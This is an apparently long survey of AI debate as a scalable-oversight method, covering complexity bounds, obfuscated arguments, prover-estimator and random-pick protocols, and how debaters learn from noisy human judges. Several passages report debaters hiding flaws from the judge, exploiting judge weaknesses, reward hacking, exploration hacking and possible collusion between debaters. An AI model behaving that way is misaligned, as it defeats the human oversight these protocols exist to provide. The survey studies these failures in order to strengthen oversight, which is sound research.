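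For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds, although nobody could go through all the numbers. Counting primes is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A program could test the numbers one by one and remember only its place and the running total. Irving and colleagues show that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, provided that both sides play perfectly. A single system that presented a solution for the same judge to check could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check.

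### Checking one step of a computation

The judge in a debate doesn't have to follow every round. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a method called *cross-examination* to show that many problems have low debate query complexity, which is the number of bits the judge must read.

Suppose a known circuit of *s* logic gates computes the answer to a yes-or-no question. Alice argues that the answer is no, and Bob argues that it is yes.

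1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with "no".
2. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The verifier reads the number of that gate, then the values of its output and its two inputs. If the gate is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is yes, Alice's list must contain a faulty gate, because a list without one would end in the right answer. If the true answer is no, Alice can write down the correct values, and any gate that Bob names will pass the check. Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits and checking it takes three more, so the verifier reads

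log₂ *s* + 3

bits. This gives the earlier figure of 23 bits for 2²⁰ gates. A circuit 1,024 times as large needs only ten more.

There is also a minimum number of bits the verifier must read. Suppose the question is whether a program passed all of 2²⁰ safety tests. If Bob says that it failed one, the verifier reads the test's 20-bit number and then its result, 21 bits in total. No debate can settle this question with fewer. The verifier chooses where to look next based on the bits it has already read, so with 20 bits there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 places it could ever look. That leaves out at least one test result, so the verdict can't depend on that result.

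If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the verifier must read at least log₂ *n* bits. A verifier that chooses bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3.

Cross-examination also works on the verifier's own reasoning. If a verifier would normally read a whole debate and then do a long calculation, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a verifier who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length. So if a debate of polynomial length can settle a problem, the verifier needs to read only a tiny part of the debate.

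Proving that an efficiently solvable problem needs much more than the minimum would be hard. A proof that such a problem requires log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also show that it requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates, and the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite was about 5*n* gates.

The bit count excludes most of the work. In the example with 23 bits, Alice writes down more than a million values and Bob has to find the wrong one. For some problems in PSPACE, both would need practically unlimited computing power. The verifier's job is also easy, because it only compares three bits with the known behaviour of a gate. A person deciding whether a contract clause is fair has no such rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions about human values a debate would require.

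### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the wrong count. Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when he can't know this in *Debate update*. They organised debates between people about physics problems and found that someone defending a wrong answer could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

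They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number. If Bob guesses each time Alice splits a range, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor. The judge then finds that Alice's last statement is true.

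The judge can't just trust Bob when he says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. To build an argument of that kind, a debater picks a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. The debater doesn't know which of the claims are false, so questioning the debater can't reveal them.

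Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it when its conclusion is wrong. This holds if the argument is short enough to check, or if the conclusion could be wrong only if the argument had many flaws. Later protocols rely on one of these two conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) require Alice to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, and Bob can then go through them one by one. An honest debater therefore needs little more computing time than it takes to produce the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If Alice drafts a contract, a person has to judge only the few sentences that Bob disputes, however long the contract is.

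This avoids obfuscated arguments, but Alice has to produce the full justification for a conclusion. In the original version, Alice could defend conclusions whose justification was far too long to write down, which was much of what made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for disagreement between people. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study, claiming that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob challenges that figure, a sample of raters answers the question, and Alice wins if their answers come close enough to 75%. The number of answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It is of order *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final result is to small errors in such percentages.

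But this number can still be very large. When *K* is 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million answers about the one disputed step. A more careful proof could probably lower the figure, but the protocol tests whether Alice's percentage is right to within a sixth of a percentage point, and even an ordinary opinion poll would need roughly 260,000 people for that precision.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

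In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) propose a debate in which Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. They compare the problem to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither its author nor the reviewer can say where they are.

Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that sub-claim until it reaches one the judge can decide. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was.

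Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither system knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and Alice earns little. If Alice hides the flaw again among ten further sub-claims, Bob's error shrinks to about one point.

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. Bob can reject the conclusion by claiming that exactly one sub-claim is false, while still giving each a 90% chance of being true. An honest Alice can therefore win only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion depends little on small errors about the sub-claims. If she has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. This makes debate less useful, but it doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

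Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist for claims that rest on enough independent evidence, although a person may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent. Beth Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The protocol excludes any argument in which every step has to be correct, such as a mathematical proof.

The revised version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) suggests that computers could check the mathematical steps and leave the rest to debate. It also corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. Under the new definition, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims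 has a ρ of 10.

The corrected theorem still leaves practical problems. It guarantees the right incentives on average over many questions, but not on each one. Bob's best estimates depend on Alice's strategy, so a developer would have to keep retraining Bob as Alice changes. The proof shows that good estimates exist, but it constructs them from the correct answers, which nobody has. The bound on Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step, and for ten sub-claims this factor alone is about a billion.

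### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues let Bob choose a sub-claim at random. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and she claims that 66 of them do. If a majority doesn't, then at most 49 papers do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the individual papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching a false claim, which is just over 1/4.

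If Alice claims the support of only 50 papers, one mistake would overturn the majority. A random pick may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

Li and colleagues measure this with the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers about them would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is ρ.

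When Alice claims 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. A weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. When Alice claims 50 papers, each one is a sensitive block and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. This is the same ρ as in the revised definition of stability.

Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims that Alice got wrong form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so each of Bob's picks has at least a 1/ρ chance of being one of them.

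The judge may also be unable to tell whether a paper is correct. In that case, Alice breaks the chosen sub-claim into 99 smaller ones, Bob picks again, and they continue for *d* levels until the judge can decide. If the original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^*d* chance of ending at a false statement. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1 in 64, while the full tree has *q*^*d* = 99³ = 970,299 statements at the bottom. If Bob and Alice repeat the debate 191 times, Bob has at least a 95% chance of catching the lie.

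The table shows how much the form of the argument matters, assuming Alice uses the same form at all three levels and the rules permit it.

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 90 claimed true | 2.2 | 10.6 | 31 |
| Majority of 99, with 66 claimed true | 4 | 64 | 191 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 claimed true | 50 | 125,000 | About 374,000 |
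| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

In the last two rows, random debates take more work than checking every statement the argument relies on, which would take 125,000 and 970,299 checks respectively. Debate saves a lot of work when Alice has more evidence than she needs, but none when every step is essential.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

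### One system instead of two

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which tells the truth. They let a single system prove its claim to a verifier that can ask a person questions. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work for every computation that uses human judgements. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

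Chen and colleagues therefore consider computations whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The system first commits to a full list of questions and answers, and the verifier then spot-checks some of them with a person. Without the commitment, a dishonest system could adjust the list to suit the checks, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. With a cryptographic commitment, which a system with limited computing power can't break, the person has to answer on the order of 1/ε questions. If up to 1% of the answers can change without affecting the result, that is on the order of 100 questions, however many the computation used.

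This is closely related to the condition in the debate with random picks, since such a computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. But here everyone must agree on the whole computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice decide how to break down each claim as the debate goes on.

### Who does the checking?

For the tree with 970,299 statements, doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement, while the 191 random debates need one each. But the random debates require less work from the debaters. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the whole tree and Bob has to check it. In one random debate, Alice answers 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, or 297 in total, so all 191 debates together involve fewer than 57,000 sub-claims.

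Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better by asking for judgements alone. If the best available argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, and the statements at the bottom are all different questions, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρ^*d* answers. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 58 answers. As with hidden exceptions, if the checker asks fewer questions, there is some set of questions whose answers could reverse the conclusion but which it will probably never ask.

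The proof treats human judgement as a black box, which gives answers but can't be examined in any other way. For ordinary computations, a verifier can do better by using the program's code. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but hope some weaker form of access might help.

The minimum of 58 counts the questions that Bob asks as well as those that the judge asks, so it doesn't measure how many a person must answer. If Bob can predict the judge's decisions, Bob could run the 191 debates in advance against a copy of Alice and bring only a false statement to the judge. The person would then have to make only one decision. If Bob can't predict the decisions, the person may have to make all 191, so the saving in human work depends on how well the debaters already know the judge.

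## How many debates must be judged before the debaters learn?

Debaters that can predict a judge's decisions save the judge much work, but first they have to learn how the judge decides. The protocols in the previous section are proven to let an honest debater win in front of a known judge, but the proofs don't show that training will find the winning strategy.

Irving and colleagues hoped, among other things, that training would be stable. They warned that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer would need to make to show that a system trained by debate is safe. One step is that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better with a different strategy. They have only weak evidence for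 this step. Computers can quickly find an equilibrium in simple games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate strategies are too complex for that.

Two earlier papers, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025), study how debaters learn by treating debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. A debater can do nearly as well as the best single strategy after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, about 69,000 rounds would bring the average shortfall down to 0.1, ignoring constants. A real judge gives a verdict only on the debate that took place, but these debaters can use a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, so they never have to learn what the judge would accept.

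In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as unknown and count the mistakes debaters make while they learn. They expect AI systems to surpass people mostly by learning more about the world, and less through raw computing power, so they think a theory of oversight should be about learning.

### One verdict per debate

In their model, Alice and Bob know a class of possible verifiers but not which one is judging them. Every round has the same steps:

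1. A case arrives, such as a proposed change to a program.
2. Alice predicts the right label for it, yes or no.
3. Alice argues for that label and Bob replies, for a fixed number of turns.
4. The verifier considers the case and the arguments, and gives a verdict of yes or no.
5. The debaters see the verdict, but they never find out the right label.

The right label for a case is the one that Alice can get the verifier to accept no matter how Bob replies. Every verifier in the class must have exactly one such label for each case. An actual debate can still end in a different verdict, because Alice may argue badly or Bob may miss the best reply. In this model, a judge's bias that survives even the best debate is part of what the debaters are supposed to learn, not an error.

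### Mistakes that nobody reports

One of Lechner and colleagues' constructions can be restated as a search for a security flaw. In every round, the question is whether the same 40-file program has a flaw, and at most one file has one. Each debater can point to one file per round, and the verifier says yes only if one of those two files contains the flaw. If Alice and Bob cooperate, they can check all 40 files in 20 rounds.

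Meanwhile, Alice has to keep answering the question. If Alice says "no flaw" every time and the flaw is in the last file they check, all 20 answers are wrong. Alternating between "flaw" and "no flaw" limits the mistakes to ten. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer, because Alice must give one of the two answers at least ten times, and either answer could still be wrong when Alice gives the twentieth.

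The *debate learning dimension* generalises this count. It is defined by a game in which an adversary chooses the cases and the verdicts, as long as at least one verifier in the class fits all the verdicts so far. At the end, the adversary picks, from the verifiers that still fit, the one that makes the most of Alice's labels wrong. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can guarantee, whatever labels and arguments the debaters choose. In the search for the flaw, the dimension is ten.

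Lechner and colleagues prove that this dimension equals the best possible limit on mistakes for deterministic debaters that cooperate. If the dimension is infinite, no such limit exists. The Littlestone dimension is the corresponding limit for a learner that learns the right answer after every case. That learner knows which mistakes it has already made, while debaters have to track how many they would have made under each remaining candidate.

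The dimension limits Alice's mistakes, but not the number of debates that a person must judge. The search for the flaw takes 20 verdicts, and cases that teach the debaters something could be much further apart in other classes. The person can't stop when the mistakes stop, because nobody sees the mistakes. Lechner and colleagues don't calculate the dimension for any realistic class of judges, so we don't know whether the limit for a typical person would be ten mistakes or ten million.

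### Rewarding debaters for winning

In most proposals, each debater tries to win. Alice loses a round if the verdict differs from her label, and Bob loses if it matches. Lechner and colleagues use a tiny example to show that trying to win can prevent learning.

There is only one case, and Alice has two arguments, A and B. One is decisive, meaning that the verifier gives the right label whatever Bob says. If Alice uses the other argument, the verifier repeats Bob's reply, yes or no. Since the right label can be yes or no and the decisive argument can be A or B, there are four possible verifiers. The table shows the verdicts when the right label is yes and the decisive argument is A.

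| Alice's label | Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob agrees with Alice | Verdict if Bob disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | B | Yes | No |
| No | A | Yes | Yes |
| No | B | No | Yes |

Alice picks one of the four combinations at random and keeps using it as long as it wins. After a loss, Alice discards it and picks another at random. No strategy does better against the worst possible opponent.

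Now suppose Bob always agrees. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with "no" and argument B. This combination wins every round even though the label is wrong, so Alice never changes it. The expected number of mistakes over *T* rounds is at least *T*/4. It is about *T*/3, because Alice can also switch to this combination after losing with "no" and argument A.

If the aim is to minimise losses in the worst case, Bob has no reason to disagree. Alice might have the right label and the decisive argument from the start, and then Bob would lose every round whatever he did, so all his strategies are equally good by this standard.

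Lechner and colleagues suggest that debaters should minimise *regret* instead. Bob's regret leaves out the rounds in which Alice's label and arguments were irrefutable, since Bob couldn't have won those. If Bob always disagrees, Bob's regret is zero, and Alice loses with every combination except "yes" and argument A. Alice tries an average of 1.5 losing combinations before finding the winning one, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

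More generally, the number of mistakes can't exceed the two debaters' total regret. Alice's label is always right in an irrefutable round, and in every other round one of the debaters suffers a loss that counts as regret.

The failure in this example happens only if Bob keeps losing and never tries the other reply. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably fix this, because Bob would win as soon as he tried disagreeing. But it could be a serious problem if Bob avoided the better reply on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and consider it the main way that training could settle on the wrong behavior.

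Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters mainly by rewarding them for winning. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both debaters, learning to solve mathematics problems as Alice and to criticise the solutions as Bob, and a weaker model judged. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. When Alice trained without Bob, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because Alice learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Accuracy reached 77.3% when training used the true answers.

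So opponents can learn from a fixed judge in practice, at least on mathematics problems. But Bob also learned the judge's weaknesses. In early runs, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited the critiques to 150 words.

### Opponents or partners?

Minimising regret doesn't guarantee that opponents will learn either. Another of Lechner and colleagues' examples has one recurring question and an endless supply of questions that each come up only once. On the recurring question, the verifier always gives the right label, whatever the debaters say. The right label for every one-off question is no, and the debaters know this. But Alice has to guess which of two arguments the verifier will accept, and this varies from question to question. If she guesses wrong, Bob can get the verifier to say yes.

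If no question repeats, Alice can't expect to win more than half the rounds against the worst opponent. Worst-case regret over *T* rounds is therefore at least *T*/2, and any strategy whose regret never exceeds *T*/2 counts as optimal. One such strategy is to answer the recurring question at random every time and ignore the verdicts. If that question comes up in each of 1,000 rounds, Alice makes about 500 mistakes. Cooperating debaters make at most one, because they learn the answer from the first verdict.

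Opponents that minimise regret may still learn quickly, but the theory can't guarantee it. In the example, if Alice remembered the first verdict, her worst-case regret would be the same and she would make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate deserves more attention. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol of this kind in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that disagree about a question look for exactly where they differ, and each may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with standard debate.

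It isn't clear how an overseer could ensure that the debaters cooperate. In the theory, they share the goal of making few mistakes, but a developer can't reward this directly because nobody observes the mistakes. If the developer rewarded both debaters whenever the verifier accepted Alice's label, they would benefit from any label they could get accepted, even a wrong one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters whose rewards don't add up to zero gain a reason to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. By contrast, an opponent has a reason to expose Alice's errors even if it doesn't care about the truth.

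Jiang and colleagues assume that their models generally follow instructions, and acknowledge that dishonest models would defeat both protocols about equally. In their analysis, the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the two models agree, so accuracy depends mostly on the models and very little on the judge. This helps a weak judge if the models are honest but offers little protection if they aren't.

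### When the judge is sometimes wrong

So far the verifier has been consistent. Suppose now that the verifier may give the wrong verdict in up to five rounds of the search for the flaw. A verdict of "no" then doesn't clear the two files, because the verifier could have missed the flaw. The debaters have to check each file six times to be sure it is clean. This takes 120 rounds instead of 20, and an adversary can force a deterministic Alice to make 60 mistakes instead of ten.

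With *k* wrong verdicts and dimension *d*, the same reasoning gives *d*(*k* + 1) mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every dimension there are classes in which any learner, even a randomized one, makes on the order of *kd* mistakes.

They also give a strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average in any class. The debaters run 4*k* copies of the best strategy for a reliable verifier. In each round, Alice gives the label that most copies output. A randomly picked copy chooses the arguments, and only that copy learns from the verdict.

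Each wrong verdict can mislead only one copy, so at least 3*k* of the 4*k* copies are never misled. When the majority label is wrong, at least 2*k* copies favour it, and at least *k* of these have never been misled. The chosen copy therefore has at least a one in four chance of being one of them. A copy that is never misled can make at most *d* mistakes in the rounds when it is chosen. Together such copies make at most 4*kd* mistakes, so the majority makes at most 16*kd* on average. The debaters have to know an upper limit on *k* in advance. The guarantee is also loose, allowing 800 mistakes for five wrong verdicts and a dimension of ten.

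Wrong labels cause far fewer mistakes in ordinary online learning than wrong verdicts do in debate. If *k* of the labels are wrong and the Littlestone dimension is *L*, a randomized learner can keep its mistakes to *k* plus a term of order √(*kL*) + *L*. With *L* = 10 and 100 wrong labels in 10,000 rounds, that is about 142 mistakes, ignoring constants, or 1.4% of rounds. In a search for a flaw with *d* = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 1,010 mistakes, or about 10%. This is because an ordinary learner sees a label for every case, while a verdict gives information only about the arguments the debaters tried.

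Wrong verdicts can also arise without an adversary who watches the debaters, as another example shows. Every case has the same right label, but for each new case, one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the verifier. If the debaters choose their arguments at random, the verdict is right three-quarters of the time, and Alice can follow the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine mistakes in total. Now suppose each verdict also has a one in three chance of being replaced by the wrong label. The verdict is then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so it contains no information about the right label, and Alice is wrong half the time forever.

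Buhl and colleagues assume that the judge's random errors will average out during training and that only systematic errors matter. This example fits that assumption, because the errors come at random times but always favour the wrong label. If coin flips replaced the same share of verdicts, the verifier would still be right two-thirds of the time, and the majority of verdicts would eventually match the right label.

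*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong on a small fraction of questions, where no one knows which ones. It suggests letting Bob manipulate some of the judge's answers, so that Alice has to find arguments that survive such errors. This could make a single debate more reliable, but it leaves open how many mistakes the debaters would make while learning.

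Human judges make many errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so 42.4% of the final verdicts were still wrong.

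Not all of these count towards *k*. In Lechner and colleagues' model, a verdict can be wrong just because the debaters chose poor arguments, and better debaters might have convinced the same judge. But even a much smaller number of errors that do count could be a problem. If 100 out of 1,000 verdicts were errors of the worst kind, debaters searching for the flaw could spend all 1,000 rounds doing no better than guessing.

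Weaker AI judges aren't a dependable replacement for people. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Combining several human judges worked better. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Debaters could also learn more from a split vote than from a single yes or no. Kenton and colleagues sampled their AI judge eight times per debate and used the share of votes as the reward, which gives nine possible results instead of two. Lechner and colleagues' theorems cover only yes-or-no verdicts, so nobody knows how many mistakes this extra information would prevent.

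## How many more answers are needed when some are wrong?

Wrong answers are also a problem when a learner questions the overseer directly, without a debate. Binary search finds a spending limit in 20 answers, but a single wrong answer rules out the true limit for good. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the learner finds the right limit only about 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰).

The agent can compensate for wrong answers by asking more questions. How many more depends on the error rate, but even more on whether the user would give the same wrong answer if asked the same question again.

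### Random errors

Suppose the user sometimes taps the wrong button, so that each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The agent can ask every question several times and use the majority answer. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) credits this method to a 1991 paper by Sakakibara.

To keep the total chance of failure below 5% over 20 questions, the agent can allow each majority a 0.25% chance of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent results, the majority of *r* answers is wrong with probability at most

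e^(−2*r*(1/2 − *p*)²).

When *p* is 20%, this bound falls below 0.25% at 34 repetitions, or 680 answers in all. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that 19 repetitions, or 380 answers, are enough.

The agent needs fewer answers if it stops repeating a question once one reply has a clear lead. Gu and Xu analyse this rule in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023). A correct answer is four times as likely as a wrong one, so when one reply leads by five, the odds that it is right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The lead grows by 0.6 per answer on average, so each question takes about eight answers and the whole search about 167.

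This still wastes answers, because the agent makes sure of each reply before it moves on. Later questions would often expose an early mistake anyway. If the agent wrongly concludes that the limit is above $5,242.88, for example, the user will go on to reject most of the higher prices it asks about. *Noisy binary search* makes use of this:

1. The agent gives every possible limit the same weight.
2. It asks about the price that comes closest to splitting the total weight in half.
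3. It multiplies the weight of every limit that fits the answer by 0.8 and the weight of every other limit by 0.2.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until one limit has at least 95% of the weight.

If the first answer is no, ordinary binary search discards the upper half of the range and asks about $2,621.45. Noisy binary search leaves 20% of the weight in the upper half and asks about $3,276.81, because half of the weight now lies below that price.

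Information theory limits how well any method can do. An answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries at most 1 − H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

H(0.2) is about 0.722, so each answer carries at most 0.278 bits, and 20 bits take about 72 answers. Gu and Xu report that Burnashev and Zigangirov came close to this in 1974. For *n* equally likely candidates and a chance of failure δ, their method needs on average at most

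(log₂ *n* + log₂ (1/δ) + log₂ ((1 − *p*)/*p*)) / (1 − H(*p*))

answers, which is 95 for the spending limit. A method that may fail 5% of the time could in principle get by with slightly fewer than 72, but not much below 68. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, obtain the same leading term, log₂ *n* / (1 − H(*p*)), without assuming that the candidates are equally likely. They also point out gaps in an influential proof from 2008.

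The table gives the average number of answers for a spending limit with 2²⁰ possible values and a 5% chance of failure.

| Error rate | Bits per answer | 20 bits divided by bits per answer | Noisy binary search, at most | Repeating each question until one reply leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 | 52 | 75 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 72 | 95 | 167 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 168 | 215 | 400 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 688 | 857 | 1,500 |

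When the error rate is close to 50%, halving its distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. At an error rate of 45%, the overseer would have to give nearly 2,800 answers even at the information limit.

Random errors also add only a constant factor to the number of answers needed to find a single forbidden combination among 2²⁰. The agent can ask about each combination until "permitted" leads by three answers, then move to the next. It accepts a combination as the exception only when "forbidden" leads by 13. At an error rate of 20%, this takes about five answers per combination and fails about 3% of the time. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies the closely related problem of deciding whether there is any exception at all. It proves lower bounds on the number of answers, most of which match the best known methods to within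 a constant factor over a wide range of error rates.

### A limited number of lies

A more cautious assumption than random error is that the overseer gives at most *k* wrong answers but may give them when they do the most damage. This is the assumption in the Rényi–Ulam game, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi described in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam later reinvented. In one version, one player thinks of a number between one and a million, the other asks yes-or-no questions, and one of the answers may be a lie.

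The agent could repeat each question until it has received the same reply *k* + 1 times. Finding a spending limit this way takes at most 20(*k* + 1) + *k* answers, which is 41 for one lie and 125 for five.

Counting shows how much room there is for improvement. If at most one of *q* answers is a lie, each possible limit can produce *q* + 1 sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each position where the lie could be. Two limits must never produce the same sequence, so 2²⁰(*q* + 1) can't exceed 2^*q*. The smallest such *q* is 25, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough if the agent may ask whether the number belongs to any set it likes. For *k* lies, the condition becomes

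*n* · (C(*q*, 0) + C(*q*, 1) + … + C(*q*, *k*)) ≤ 2^*q*,

where C(*q*, *i*) is the number of ways to place *i* lies among *q* answers. For five lies, it requires at least 40 questions.

To get close to these numbers, the agent counts, for each possible limit, how many answers would have to be lies if that limit were the true one. It discards a limit only when the count exceeds *k*. *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, by Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, shows that questions of the form "is it less than this?" are enough. Their method uses log₂ *n* + *k* log₂ log₂ *n* questions, plus a term of order *k* log *k*. For a spending limit, log₂ log₂ *n* is about 4.3, so each of the first few lies adds roughly four questions. *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* (Long, 1992) proved that the total grows at most in proportion to log *n* + *k*, which is a better bound when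 there are many lies.

If a third of all the answers may be lies, no method works, even with only three candidates. Suppose the agent will ask *q* questions. Whenever a question separates the candidates, the overseer can give an answer that conflicts with only one of them. They do this until one candidate conflicts with *q*/3 answers. They then ignore that candidate and answer against whichever of the other two has fewer conflicts. At most 2*q*/3 answers conflict with those two, so both can end with at most *q*/3 conflicts, and the agent can't tell which is right. Random errors at a rate of 40% only make the search longer, so the timing of errors can matter more than their number.

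### Errors that stay the same

A user who misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it the next time too. If an error is persistent in this way, asking again only produces the same wrong answer.

The most informative questions may also be the hardest to answer correctly. In the search for a spending limit, for example, the questions left after ten answers are all about prices within about $10 of each other. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an experiment on handwritten digits that failed for this reason. The learner's queries were blurs about halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent.

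The agent can sometimes ask about related cases instead. Suppose it wants to know whether the user forbids deleting files on a live system without a backup. If there are 17 other attributes, all irrelevant, the agent can describe 131,072 different actions that combine these three features. If the user's errors on different actions are independent, asking about 19 of them works as well as asking about one action 19 times. Angluin and colleagues report that Ron and Rubinfeld used groups of related questions to learn finite automata despite frequent random persistent errors, though only to the PAC standard and for uniformly distributed sequences.

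But related questions don't help when two candidates differ on only one case. Limits of $50.00 and $50.01 disagree only about a price of $50.01. If the user has a 20% chance of being wrong about that price, and would repeat the same answer if asked again, no other question can make the agent more certain which of the two limits is right. The agent can find the approximate limit but can't reliably get it right to the cent.

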